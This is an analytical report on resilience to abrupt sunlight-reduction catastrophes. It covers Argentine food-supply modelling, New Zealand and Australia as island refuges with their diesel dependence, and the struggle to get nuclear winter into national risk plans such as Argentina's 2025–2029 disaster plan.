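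These foods do much more good when countries keep trading. Rivers and colleagues modelled the world's food supply in the 150-teragram scenario to estimate what share of people could get 2,100 kilocalories a day. If food trade stopped and nobody adapted, the share was 15%. It rose to 51% when countries wasted less, rationed their stores and fed people before animals and biofuel plants, and to 68% when they added all the resilient foods. With trade, the same measures could feed 69% of people without resilient foods and 109% with them, so only the combination of trade and resilient foods could feed everyone. The researchers assume that governments or donors would already have spent $30–300 million on preparation.

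### The Argentine study

In *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear* (2024), Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues applied the same model to a single country. They considered only Spanish-speaking Latin America, because others were already studying English-speaking countries. They scored countries on their supply chains, political stability, government effectiveness and ability to feed themselves in a nuclear winter. They identified Argentina, Uruguay and Chile as priorities, and chose Argentina because it could produce the most. It also has oil, gas, fertile land and a fairly well-developed transport network.

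The model uses linear optimization to divide stored and newly produced food among different uses each month for ten years, keeping as many people alive as possible within limits on how much each source can supply. The inputs are farm statistics from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the crop losses that Xia's team calculated. The Argentine version assumes that everyone gets an equal share.

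The researchers first ran the model for today's climate, and then for four responses to the 150-teragram scenario. In the first response, Argentina shares out its stored food but keeps producing meat and biofuel much as before. In the second, it redirects the crops used by those industries to feed people. The third adds relocated crops, seaweed and factory-made foods. The fourth adds greenhouses over all currently irrigated land and nearly doubles the cropland, from 37 to 72 million hectares, within three years.

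Argentine farms now produce about 28,000 kcal of human-edible food per inhabitant per day. Most of this feeds animals or goes into fuel, which leaves a net supply of about 4,800 kcal. In the 150-teragram scenario, gross output falls to about 30% of today's level. That is still about 8,400 kcal per person, four times what people need, although it is described in the study's abstract as too little for the population. The shortage arises because animals and biofuel plants still take most of the crops, leaving about 1,500 kcal per person, or 71% of the country's needs.

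Redirecting the crops raises the net supply to about 7,800 kcal, and the full set of measures to 14,000. To calculate how many people each supply could feed, the table multiplies it by a population of 45 million and divides by the study's daily requirement of 2,100 kcal.

| Situation | Kcal per Argentine per day | People fed |
|---|---|---|
| Today, all edible crops | 28,000 | 600 million |
| Today, after feed and biofuel | 4,800 | 103 million |
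| 150 teragrams, industries continue | 1,500 | 32 million |
| 150 teragrams, crops redirected | 7,800 | 167 million |
| 150 teragrams, all measures | 14,000 | 300 million |

Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues write that Argentine exports could save almost 300 million people from famine. By this arithmetic, however, the 300 million include Argentina's own population, and the surplus would feed about 255 million people abroad. The abstract mentions feeding all of Latin America as a possibility, but the surplus would not be enough for that.

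About half of the gain over the first response comes from redirecting crops, which is also the easiest part to believe because the food already exists. A chicken eats about eight calories for every calorie of meat it provides, and cattle eat more than thirty. The team's earlier policy report, *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction* (Torres, Sevilla and colleagues, 2023), ranks redirection first for food production, changes to farming second, and seaweed, fishing and factory foods lower.

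It is less clear how much of this gain would come from a government plan. If grain became scarce, its price would rise and many farmers would sell it as food rather than feed it to cattle. García Martínez and colleagues expect market forces to encourage this switch, citing the experience of the Second World War, so the supply of 1,500 kcal is a pessimistic baseline. At that level, 29% of Argentines, or 13 million people, would be without food. That is about ten times as many as Xia's team estimates, even though both estimates use the same crop losses. The difference presumably comes from how the two models treat livestock, fuel crops and stores. Planning could still save lives by speeding up the switch and getting food to people who could not pay the higher prices.

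The other half of the gain depends mostly on new farmland. The researchers report that 43 million hectares in Argentina are easy to cultivate, so about 29 million of the 35 million hectares they add would be on harder land. In a separate estimate of the output from more farmland, they acknowledge that harder land might yield less but keep yields per hectare constant. Greenhouses would also have to spread very quickly. One plan the team cites would expand Argentina's greenhouses from 6,500 hectares to about 2.3 million in two years. If the new land, greenhouses and new foods together produced only half of what the model estimates, the supply would be 10,900 kcal, enough to feed 234 million people.

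The assumed daily calorie requirement affects the result less. Using the 1,911 kcal per person that Xia's team used, instead of the study's 2,100 kcal, would raise the number of people who could be fed to 330 million. If the cold made people need 10% more than 2,100 kcal, the number would fall to 273 million.

A loss of fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery would matter more. In today's climate, it would cut yields by 35% for rice and 48% for maize, with wheat and soybeans in between. If Argentina lost 48% of its output on top of the losses from the cold, the best case would feed 156 million people instead of 300 million. But even with redirection alone, the country would still have about 4,100 kcal per person, nearly twice what its people need. The claim that Argentina could feed itself is much stronger than the claim about exports. With redirection, output would have to fall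 by 73% beyond the losses from the cold before the country ran short.

### How much soot?

The size of the shock is in dispute. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, identifies major uncertainties at every step from the explosions to their effects on society and recommends that American agencies support systematic comparisons of the models. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided.

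Much of the disagreement is about how much of a modern city would burn and how high the soot would rise. Published estimates range from no chance of a nuclear winter to certainty. A group at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found much milder effects than Alan Robock, Xia's colleague at Rutgers, and his collaborators did. Outsiders cannot easily check the Los Alamos calculations because the data and code are hard to obtain. Many of the studies that predict a severe winter rely on the same few climate simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

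ALLFED can reply that it prepares for a possibility and does not need to show the worst case is likely. This is a good reason to study resilient foods, but the argument for an Argentine plan depends heavily on the amount of soot. With 47 teragrams, the largest amount that Xia's team considered for a war between India and Pakistan, Argentina loses 33% of its main crop and fish calories and nobody there starves, even if the country keeps its livestock. With 16 teragrams, its production rises slightly. If the soot estimates are too high, Argentina has little need for a plan to save its own people, and the reason to have one is the food it could send abroad.

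Other countries would still need that food. Without trade, 47 teragrams would leave about 2.5 billion people with nothing to eat by the end of the second year, even if people ate half the grain now fed to animals. But Xia's team also calculated that everyone would get about 2,000 kcal a day in the worst year if the world traded freely, shared its food equally, gave all edible feed to people and wasted no food at home. *Famine deaths due to the climatic effects of nuclear war*, an online estimate, puts the likely death toll lower than its author first thought because of this figure. People are unlikely to cooperate that fully after a nuclear war, but the figure suggests that in a moderate nuclear winter most deaths would come from failures to share food.

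### Time, fuel and public order

The Argentine model covers food but leaves out most of what food production depends on. Rivers and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their global model, which ignores hoarding, riots, migration, financial collapse and the loss of trade in fertilizer and seeds. They regard their results as an upper limit on how many people would survive the famine. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues leave industrial breakdown for later study and note that cooperation is not guaranteed, even within Argentina. Its provinces have their own constitutions and rules on land use and disasters, so they might resist an order from the national government to slaughter cattle or plow up pasture.

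Argentina has some protection because it is not a target in the scenario and it produces oil and gas. But it would still need imported farm supplies and machinery, and many of the factories that make them are in the countries at war.

Every measure except redirection is slow to start. In the Argentine model, sugar and protein from factories go to animals and contribute only about 200 kcal per person per day between the 15th and 35th months. In the global model, Nigeria without trade would run short of food in the first six months, before most resilient foods could be available. Argentina would have more time because it could live on redirected grain while it cleared land and built greenhouses, and this is a large part of its advantage.

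There is also very little field evidence. No one has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter, and researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED were still running the first growth-chamber trials in early 2026. The 2025 review recommends many other tests. For example, researchers could plant relocated crops in a cool, dry field shaded with mesh, build a paper-to-sugar plant by working around the clock, or see how quickly ordinary farmers can switch crops. Some of these tests would be cheap, and a bad result could remove much of the surplus the models predict.

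### Would Argentina export the food?

Xia's team assumed that every country would stop exporting, and governments have restricted food exports in much smaller crises. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models food trade as a network that is robust to small shocks but vulnerable to large ones. In the 150-teragram scenario, most countries could lose between half and all of their food imports.

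Rivers and colleagues answer that countries are more likely to export if they can produce more, so preparation would help to keep trade going. Argentina would also have selfish reasons to sell. Food exports would pay for the imports that keep its farms and infrastructure running, and feeding its neighbors would reduce the risk of a refugee crisis at its borders. With the full set of measures, it would have a surplus of almost 12,000 kcal per person per day.

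But a government in the first year of a nuclear winter would not know that its harvests would hold up. It might reasonably store its surplus in the first months, when importers would be most desperate. The reply is therefore stronger for later years than for the first. Agreements made in advance might help, though the 2025 review warns that countries may break them in such a crisis if nobody can enforce them.

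### Why the planners look south

Most of the climate science behind this work comes from the Northern Hemisphere. Xia and Robock are at Rutgers, and their co-authors include researchers in Potsdam and Barcelona. National food planning, however, has clustered around people with links to the Southern Hemisphere, partly because of the climate. In Rivers and colleagues' model without trade, factory-made food helps most in countries outside the tropics, where the ground would largely freeze. A northern government would have to build those factories after a war that might have destroyed its industry. Argentina, by contrast, can begin by giving people the grain it already grows, and New Zealand exports several times as much food energy as its people eat.

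Personal connections, such as Denkenberger's post in Christchurch and García Martínez's ties to ORCG, explain some of the rest. The Argentine team also thanked two New Zealand researchers for comments. ALLFED has written reports on Australia and the United States, and one author has called for similar planning in Norway. The national plans that García Martínez and colleagues describe in their review are for Argentina and New Zealand, although the countries that could grow the most cheap seaweed include Indonesia, Nigeria, India, Angola and the Philippines.

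## Islands as refuges: New Zealand and Australia

The Argentine study was about whether a country could feed itself, and perhaps its neighbors, through years of darkness. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, researchers in New Zealand, want a country to survive a global catastrophe with its industry and institutions still working, so that it can help rebuild civilization elsewhere. Boyd runs Adapt Research, a small consultancy in the South Island town of Reefton, and Wilson is a professor of public health at the University of Otago, Wellington.

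In this research, a refuge is a place whose people can survive a catastrophe and then help civilization recover. A shelter only has to keep people alive until they can return to a society that still works, as the London Underground did during the Blitz. A bunker is a type of building that can serve as either, depending on who is inside and what they can do when they come out. A family with ten years of canned food has a good shelter but could not restart a power grid. Ordinary national resilience is a country's ability to keep going through a shock such as an earthquake, usually with help from abroad. People in a refuge have to manage without that help, possibly for years, and still be able to help others.

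Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, named isolation, self-sufficiency and surface-independence (the ability to do without the Earth's surface) as marks of a good refuge. The last of these led them to consider refuges underground and in space, where it is hard to grow food and dispose of waste. Turchin and Green (2019), in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, matched existing islands to different risks and budgets. Boyd and Wilson's candidates are whole countries, which already have farms, hospitals and universities, so nobody has to build the refuge or persuade people to live in it.

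Wilson and Boyd came to the subject through public health. In *Can pandemic threats justify border closure for island nations like NZ?* (2017), they and their colleagues weighed the costs and benefits of closing New Zealand's border to keep out a new disease. They found that in some very severe pandemics, a quick closure would benefit the country overall, despite the harm to tourism and trade.

### Ranking the islands

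Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, then asked which islands could best protect humanity. They compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, rated each in nine domains covering location, population, resources and society, and combined the ratings into one score. According to Global Voices' *Is the Caribbean apocalypse-proof?* (2020), Wilson thought that smaller islands might well survive too, but he was looking for a "technologically-adept population that could repopulate the earth". Australia came first and New Zealand a close second. The table below gives the scores reported by ScienceAlert.

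A year later the pair added five factors in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*. The top three stayed in the same order, but Australia's lead over New Zealand grew from 0.03 to 0.07. Japan and Cuba came next, according to Newswise.

The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether islands could keep people out. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review that Boyd co-wrote, cites a comparison in which islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people and other places had 194. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere. Some places with land borders, such as Western Australia, also kept the virus out for long periods, so good organization can partly make up for geography. But freight kept moving throughout the pandemic, so it hardly tested whether islands could live without imports.

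Imports matter more in the ranking for nuclear winter. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (2022), Boyd and Wilson began with 38 islands and removed those that could not produce 2,200 kcal per person per day. With 150 teragrams of soot, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu passed. Three more, Mauritius, Indonesia and the Philippines, passed with 5 teragrams. Boyd and Wilson then ranked these eight on 13 factors, including energy, manufacturing, social cohesion, defense and health security, and averaged the ranks. The nuclear-winter figures in the table come from their summary of the preprint, and peer review changed some of the numbers but not the main conclusions.

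| | Australia | New Zealand | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic score, first study | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Pandemic score, second study | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Kcal per person per day with 150 teragrams of soot | 9,483 | 4,000 | 3,486 |
| Extra people the country could feed | 85 million | 4.2 million | 214,000 |
| Energy produced as a share of energy used | 320% | 76% | 88% |
| Average rank on 13 factors (1 is best) | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

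The food figures are less reliable than they appear because Boyd and Wilson took their crop losses from a 2021 draft of the modeling by Xia's team. In that draft Australia loses 27% of its output, while in the later version it gains 24%.

The order also depends on how the factors are weighted, and averaging the ranks treats them all as equally important. Of the three leaders, Australia has the best figures for food, energy, manufacturing, defense, education and health security. Iceland does best on infrastructure, internet use, social cohesion and social capital, a measure that includes health, equality and crime. Counting only social cohesion, social capital and political stability would reverse the order, with Iceland first and Australia last. Treating food and energy as decisive would put Australia even further ahead than its average rank suggests, because a rank of first does not show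 how large its surplus is. Jehn and colleagues decline to weight such factors, since the evidence cannot settle whether low inequality matters more than, say, a domestic supply of fertilizer, and the choice depends partly on values.

Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands are hard cases for the definition of a refuge. They could probably feed themselves, and their people might keep up a traditional way of life after a global collapse, which would help prevent human extinction. But neither country has the industry to help rebuild a technological civilization, so they offer much less protection against a permanent collapse.

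### Plenty of food, little diesel

Boyd and Wilson have studied New Zealand more closely than any other country. In a study published in April 2023, they and Marnie Prickett calculated how much food would be available if the country stopped exporting it. Its food exports contain about 8,150 kcal per New Zealander per day, 3.9 times what people eat. If a severe nuclear winter cut production by 61%, as Xia's team estimated, the food now exported would still supply about 3,200 kcal, or one and a half times what people eat. Most of it would be milk products. The diet would lack nothing essential for survival, according to RNZ's *Nuclear winter wouldn't stop NZ producing enough food to feed itself* (2023), but the researchers warned that farming could collapse without imports.

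Diesel is the clearest example. It runs the tractors, the milk tankers, the trucks that carry nearly all of New Zealand's food, and the ships between its islands. The country closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel, mostly from Singapore, South Korea and Japan.

In *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* (2024), Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues calculated how much diesel New Zealand would need just to grow its food and take it to processing plants. They considered wheat, potatoes and milk in turn, as if each were the only food. In a normal climate with short trips, wheat for the whole population would take 5.4 million liters a year, potatoes 12.3 million and milk 38.7 million. In a severe nuclear winter, farmers would have to work 2.6 times as much land, and wheat would need 13 to 15 million liters.

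New Zealand normally burns about 10 million liters of diesel a day, so a year of wheat would take about half a day's worth, or a day and a half's worth in a severe nuclear winter. The 213 million liters that the government planned to make fuel companies store would last 21 days at normal use, or about seven months if everyone used 90% less. The article's text gives 28 days, but that figure includes another week's supply that the government meant to buy. If reserved for farms and food trucks, the 213 million liters would be enough for years, but diesel usually keeps for only 6 to 24 months.

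The greater danger is therefore that other users would burn the diesel first, rather than that the country has too little to grow food. Each day's delay in rationing would use up most of the diesel needed to grow a year's wheat, even in a severe nuclear winter. New Zealand's fuel plan gives priority to emergency services, health care and food distribution, but apparently not to farm machinery. However, the minimum diesel requirement leaves out milling, delivery to shops and everything else a working society uses diesel for. Farmers would also need to plant almost three times as much wheat as they do now, or seven times as much in a severe nuclear winter.

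For a longer crisis, Boyd and colleagues recommend biodiesel from canola. Fuelling wheat farming would take about 4,600 hectares of canola in a normal climate and 35,000 in a severe winter. New Zealand grew 710 hectares in 2020. One existing plant that makes canola oil for food has roughly the right capacity, but it would need extra equipment to turn the oil into fuel.

Growing food in cities would save some fuel, but not much. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, measured lawns, parks and sports fields from aerial images of Palmerston North, a city of about 92,000 people. If residents planted peas on three-quarters of the suitable land, they could feed 20% of the population. Potatoes on 1,140 hectares just outside the city would feed the rest, and another 110 hectares of canola would fuel the machinery. The city's own land would feed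 only 3% in the worst nuclear-winter case, which is deliberately pessimistic because it combines the largest crop losses with second-best crops. But the calculations assume that the water and electricity stay on, which a refuge would have to ensure.

### How a well-fed country could fail

Food and fuel are the easiest parts of the problem to measure. New Zealand also imports valves, lubricants, tire rubber, electronics and most of its medicines, and often flies in foreign engineers to repair important machines. Boyd and Wilson describe a slow decline in which parts wear out and nobody can replace them. A dairy plant might lose a pump, or a power station might lose a control unit. Crews patch the equipment with parts from other machines until those run out too, and each breakdown makes the next repair harder. Meanwhile, people who depend on imported drugs become ill or die, including some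 whose skills the country needs. In the worst case, New Zealand would end up with 18th-century agriculture.

The government heard a similar warning in the 1980s. According to the McGuinness Institute, a New Zealand think tank, the ecologist Wren Green led a government-funded investigation that produced *New Zealand after Nuclear War* in 1987. Green and his co-authors expected fundamental disruption even if no bomb fell on the country and its climate did not change.

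This challenges a core assumption of the field. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord found it hard to see why New Zealand would not survive a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. If he is right, a nuclear war is very unlikely to be an existential catastrophe, since at least one industrial society would remain. Boyd and Wilson accept that extinction is unlikely but argue that survival with technology intact depends on preparations nobody has made. If so, nuclear war should rank somewhat higher among existential risks, even by the field's own standards.

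Researchers have described how a collapse could happen without showing how likely it is. Nobody has modeled how quickly New Zealand's machinery would fail or how far people could improvise. Jehn and colleagues offer some reasons for hope. New Zealand makes some of its own nitrogen fertilizer, and its soils may hold enough phosphorus for years or decades. Cuba has coped with limited trade and shortages of fuel, fertilizer and pesticides, although it was never cut off completely.

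Boyd and Wilson set up the Aotearoa New Zealand Catastrophe Resilience Project (Aotearoa is the Māori name for the country) to fill in the missing detail. They planned workshops, surveys of experts in each industry, interviews and a short draft of a national plan, and the project published its main report in 2023. Boyd's *Submission to the New Zealand Government* describes the project as independent and philanthropically funded. The early money came from funders at the core of the field. The Long-Term Future Fund gave a grant for the nuclear-winter ranking, and the FTX Future Fund gave one for the project.

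In 2026, fighting in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and gave the researchers a partial test. According to Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, Boyd said they had published on the fuel problem in 2023 and New Zealand's foreign ministry had modeled this scenario in July 2025. The government refurbished two tanks at Marsden Point, the old refinery site, for up to NZ$21.6 million. The tanks came into use in July, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand activates strategic diesel reserve amid supply risks* (2026), and hold about 90 million liters. That is nine days of normal use, and the agreement runs only until August 2027, according to the New Zealand Government's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026).

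Australia had 34 days of diesel at the end of October and 43 fuel ships on the way, according to Xinhua's *Australia's diesel stocks rise to 34 days amid global supply disruptions* (2026). The Hormuz crisis confirmed that Australia and New Zealand depend on distant shipping lanes. But fuel ships kept arriving, so the crisis is little guide to how either country would cope with a year without them. Nine extra days of diesel would help in another such crisis, but in a nuclear winter they would help only if the government cut off most users almost immediately.

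### Does the refuge argument hold?

The case for preparing a refuge is that a catastrophe could wreck industrial society in most of the world but spare a few islands. If those islands kept their technology, they could help everyone else recover, or at least keep the collapse from being permanent. Preparing them would make this more likely, at a modest cost and without creating new dangers.

Whether an island would be spared depends on the catastrophe. Jehn and colleagues found no country that is resilient to every catastrophe. Australia came up most often in the studies they reviewed, but they point out that a small group of researchers wrote many of those studies. New Zealand has active volcanoes and is unusually exposed to solar storms, which can damage power grids. The distance that keeps a disease out also makes spare parts hard to get, and it doesn't protect against AI, the danger that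 the field's British and American core ranks first.

Australia might be a target in a nuclear war because it is a military ally of the United States and hosts Pine Gap, an American-Australian intelligence base near Alice Springs. Boyd and Wilson worry that an attacker might explode a weapon high above the base, producing an electromagnetic pulse that destroys electronics over a wide area. Boyd thinks New Zealand would probably suffer from a pulse aimed at Australia. But such a pulse reaches roughly to the horizon, which is about 2,200 kilometers away for an explosion 400 kilometers up. New Zealand is nearly 4,000 kilometers from Pine Gap, so it would be out of range unless the weapon exploded much farther east. It would still lose its best hope of a trading partner. Boyd therefore proposes preparing at least two islands, in different hemispheres.

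Borders would be easier to hold in a pandemic than in a famine. A government that closes its airports can keep most infected travelers out. In a severe nuclear winter, by Boyd and Wilson's figures, Indonesia would be short of food for 44 million people and the Philippines for 61 million. Hungry people, or an army, might set out for Australia by sea. Sending food north would probably be kinder and safer than trying to stop the boats, but it would take ships and fuel, and Australia's whole surplus would not cover the two countries' combined shortfall.

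The claim that an island could help the rest of the world recover has the least support. Australia's score for manufactured exports is about 4% of China's, and New Zealand's is less than 1%, so neither country could supply the world with turbines or microchips. They could preserve seeds, records, trained people and working institutions, which might be valuable if other industrial regions were damaged but not destroyed. They could therefore more plausibly help other survivors than restart civilization themselves.

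Boyd and Wilson list many possible measures, from stockpiling seed to running farm machinery on electricity, but in 2022 they had not ranked them or worked out which were worth the money. Many would be useful even without a global catastrophe, since a country with its own farm fuel is better off in any oil crisis.

The existence of a refuge could make a catastrophe more likely, because people who believe that humanity will survive a nuclear war might do less to prevent one. This seems unlikely of the leaders who control the weapons, since they and their families live in the countries that would be hit. The effect on donors and researchers is more plausible. Someone who cares mainly about extinction could take Ord's view of New Zealand as a reason to spend less on preventing nuclear war. The best protection against that mistake is to be honest about how fragile the refuge is. Boyd and Wilson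 have been honest about this, and they have also criticized their own earlier work for paying too little attention to trade.

Island refuges would also need rules on whom to admit. In a pandemic, each new arrival could endanger everyone, so governments could arguably keep even citizens out for a time. New Zealand rationed quarantine places for its own citizens during COVID-19, and many of those stuck abroad resented it. In a famine, a newcomer only uses up food, so turning people away is much harder to justify while there is a surplus. But Australia and New Zealand together could feed only about 89 million extra people, roughly 1% of humanity. They could choose by citizenship, family ties, useful skills, distance or lottery. Choosing by skill best fits the aim of rebuilding civilization, but it would mean turning away hungry neighbors in favor of foreign engineers.

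Islanders have not agreed to serve as a refuge for humanity, and Boyd and Wilson left open how the people of a chosen island would feel about that role. Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, found that most New Zealanders want their government to plan for such disasters. But people could easily support protecting New Zealand without wanting it to be humanity's backup. The researchers' public case has also shifted toward protecting New Zealanders. In 2020 they wrote about the long-term survival of humanity, and by 2026 they were talking mostly about whether New Zealanders could grow food, move goods and get medicines.

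### Public refuges and private bunkers

Some wealthy people prepare for catastrophe by buying remote land or building bunkers, and New Zealand has a reputation as a place to do so. Boyd and Wilson want public planning that would protect everyone in the country, not only the people who paid for a bunker. It would cover things no household can buy for itself, such as a fuel refinery, a rationing scheme or a working port.

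A bunker owner could reply that the bunker costs taxpayers nothing and that a sealed room is safer than an open country once a deadly pathogen has arrived. The second point is a good one, and it is why Baum and colleagues wanted refuges that could function independently of the surface. A large bunker with a varied, skilled crew and the means to grow food might qualify. One that holds a family and its staff does not, because its occupants would eventually come out needing doctors, farmers and spare parts. The owner would then be relying on New Zealand's public preparations to have preserved these, and if they had not, the bunker would only have postponed the problem.

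## Putting global catastrophes into national risk plans

Rationing diesel in New Zealand or redirecting cattle feed in Argentina would require a government plan. Governments mostly write plans for hazards listed in a national risk assessment, in which officials rank hazards by likelihood and harm. An all-hazards assessment compares floods, epidemics, cyberattacks and industrial accidents on the same scales, so that ministers can see which deserve attention first. ORCG has tried to get abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios into government risk plans in Latin America. Advocates in Australia have pressed their government to prepare for AI and other global dangers.

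### How governments rank hazards

Officials usually start by asking each ministry which events could do serious harm. They describe each event as a scenario, often a bad but plausible version of it. Specialists then estimate how likely it is to happen within a set period and how it would affect lives, the economy and essential services. Officials convert these estimates into scores and plot them on a grid called a risk matrix.

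Britain's National Risk Register of 2023 is a convenient model because its scales are public. For accidents and natural hazards, the likelihood scale covers the next five years. A chance below 0.2% scores 1, and a chance above 25% scores 5. On the scale for deaths, 41 to 200 scores 3, and anything above 1,000 scores 5. Each step on either scale is roughly a fivefold increase.

Suppose a country has a serious flood every other year on average, and faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a famine that would kill a million people. Many matrices combine the two scores by multiplying them. On the British scales, that gives the following result:

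| | Common flood | Extreme famine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 50 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 25 | 1,000 |
| Chance within five years | 97% | 0.5% |
| Likelihood score | 5 | 2 |
| Impact score | 3 | 5 |
| Likelihood × impact | 15 | 10 |

The famine causes forty times as many expected deaths, but the flood ranks higher, mainly because the impact score is capped. A famine that kills a million people gets the same impact score as an accident that kills 1,001. If the scale kept rising by one point for each fivefold increase in deaths, the famine would score 9 for impact and 18 overall, and would rank above the flood.

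A longer horizon would also reverse the order. The famine has a 9.5% chance of happening over a century, which raises its likelihood score to 4 and its total to 20, even with the cap. Five years is a sensible period for officials who are deciding what to buy now and will revise the list in a few years anyway, but it is too short for deciding whether to keep seed stocks or write a rationing law, which could be useful for decades.

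The famine in the example is not far from published estimates. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Seguridad alimentaria en Argentina* (2023), the Spanish edition of ORCG's report on Argentine food security, cites a 10% chance of an almost total loss of world food production this century, or about 1 in 1,000 a year. The example's death toll is close to the worst case that Xia's team calculated for Argentina.

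But the 10% figure comes from Denkenberger and Pearce, who founded this line of research, and it can't be confirmed from past events. The famine has a higher expected death toll than the flood only if its yearly chance is above 1 in 40,000. An official who suspects the true chance is lower, or who distrusts any such estimate, can leave the famine out without making an arithmetic mistake.

Better scales therefore don't solve the problem of assessing risks that have no precedent. Secrecy can keep other risks out of an assessment. Military planners tend to keep their nuclear war scenarios secret, so the officials responsible for food and water may never work through the consequences. Governments sometimes also withhold work that is less obviously military. In 2022 Australia's Office of National Intelligence finished an assessment of climate change as a security threat, and the government declined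 to publish it.

### An invitation in Buenos Aires

Argentina is the best test of whether an outside group can change such a list. A 2016 law created a national system for risk management and civil protection (SINAGIR), which links the national government, the provinces, scientific agencies and civil society. Its first national plan ran from 2018 to 2023. When ORCG began working in Argentina in early 2023, 19 technical commissions were preparing the next plan, for 2024–2030.

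Silvia La Ruffa, who ran SINAGIR's executive secretariat, wrote a prologue to ORCG's report in June 2023. She noted that sunlight reduction was outside the scope of the national plan, so she invited ORCG to join the official register of associations and, through it, a consultative council of civil-society organizations. She also hoped that ORCG's recommendations could be useful in the new plan.

This response was friendly but limited. The consultative council gives advice, while the technical commissions draft the plan. The government had also held its public consultation on the new plan at the end of 2022, before ORCG's team started work.

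In a fundraising appeal that summer, ORCG, then called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, reported that it had joined the register and would contribute a section on sunlight reduction. It told donors that this would make Argentina's plan the first in the world to include one. The claim was more modest by December, when JorgeTorresC and colleagues wrote that ORCG's chapter had gone into the working manual of Technical Commission No. 7, which dealt with information and risk scenarios. They listed it as a chapter proposal that the government had published internally, so outsiders could not read it.

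That same month, Javier Milei became president and began to shrink the national government. The plan for 2024–2030 was never published under that name. Officials revised the draft to fit the new structure of the state, merging subjects and keeping ten commissions. They presented a plan for 2025–2029 to SINAGIR's national council in August 2025, and the security minister approved it on 14 April 2026, more than a year into the period it covers (Ministerio de Seguridad Nacional, *Resolución 334/2026*, 2026).

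### What Argentina approved

The 67-page annex to that resolution, Argentina's *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres 2025-2029*, does not mention sunlight reduction or nuclear winter. The nearest entry is in a list of the indirect effects of volcanic eruptions, which includes ash that stays in the atmosphere, along with acid rain, landslides and tsunamis. The plan treats airborne ash mainly as a danger to aircraft and as something that falls on farms and towns, and does not discuss an eruption that cools the whole planet.

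ORCG's prediction was therefore wrong. The chapter may still be in a working manual, but it is not in the approved plan. ORCG had counted the manual as a success in getting the risk into laws or plans, but the annex suggests that ORCG only taught officials about the risk.

The plan includes one kind of global catastrophe, pandemics. Its tables list them, along with epidemics and endemic diseases, among the hazards of all five regions of the country. Pandemics don't have their own chapter but are covered in one on resilient communities, which calls for the health sector to write specific protocols for preparing and responding. The plan does not include AI, another of ORCG's chosen risks.

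Argentina's method is different from Britain's, so a cap on impact scores cannot explain the omission. The tables grade each region's exposure to each hazard from "very high" to "nonexistent", but they don't estimate how often an event will happen or how many people it would kill. This works well for deciding that Mendoza needs earthquake drills more than Buenos Aires does. It is of little use for a hazard that would darken the sky over every province at once, because officials would learn nothing from comparing regions.

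Argentina's record strongly supports the emphasis on familiar disasters. Floods account for 60% of the country's disasters and 95% of the economic losses, according to 2016 World Bank figures that the drafters cite. El Cronista's *Contra inundaciones, incendios y sequías* (2026) reported the plan's approval and presented it as a plan against floods, fires and droughts, which accurately describes most of it.

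The annex acknowledges that Argentina has never given earthquakes the importance they deserve, because they have not usually struck the most populated areas. Yet a 1944 earthquake destroyed the city of San Juan and killed 10,000 people, which the plan calls the worst catastrophe in the country's history. This suggests that a hazard with no modern precedent is much more likely to be neglected.

Drought, by contrast, kept its own chapter in the new plan. It was already ruining harvests when SINAGIR created a commission for it in 2022, during a three-year La Niña, a cooling of the tropical Pacific that often brings drought to Argentina.

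Nobody has publicly explained why ORCG's chapter was dropped. The cut from 19 commissions to ten and the loss of a sympathetic official are both likely reasons. Either would point to a weakness in ORCG's strategy, which depends on earning the trust of people in government, because an election can replace most of them in a week. Officials may also have read the chapter and decided that the danger was too remote, or that a civil-protection agency was the wrong body to handle it.

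A sunlight scenario could still be introduced in three ways under the approved plan without another ministerial resolution. Under the plan, the commission on information and risk scenarios is to produce regular scenarios for officials to use in decisions and training. Each commission also has to write a yearly work program, and an interim report on the whole plan is due in 2026–27.

Planning for nuclear winter might fare better as part of the work on drought. ORCG's report listed the agriculture department's office for monitoring farm emergencies among the bodies that could help draw up a response, and that office was already one of the drought commission's two coordinators. A plan for a nationwide harvest failure would be useful in a severe drought as well as in a nuclear winter, so farm officials could write it without first agreeing on the odds of nuclear war.

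### Brazil and the OECD

ORCG hoped to try again in Brazil. In April 2025 it saw a chance to get global catastrophes into the national risk management plan, and appealed for $50,000 to $85,000 to publish a technical report and policy briefs. It wanted Brazil to add sunlight reduction to its risk register and carry out a response plan. The response plan was the more important request, given what happened in Argentina, because it would need an agency to run it. The campaign does not seem to have produced a public result.

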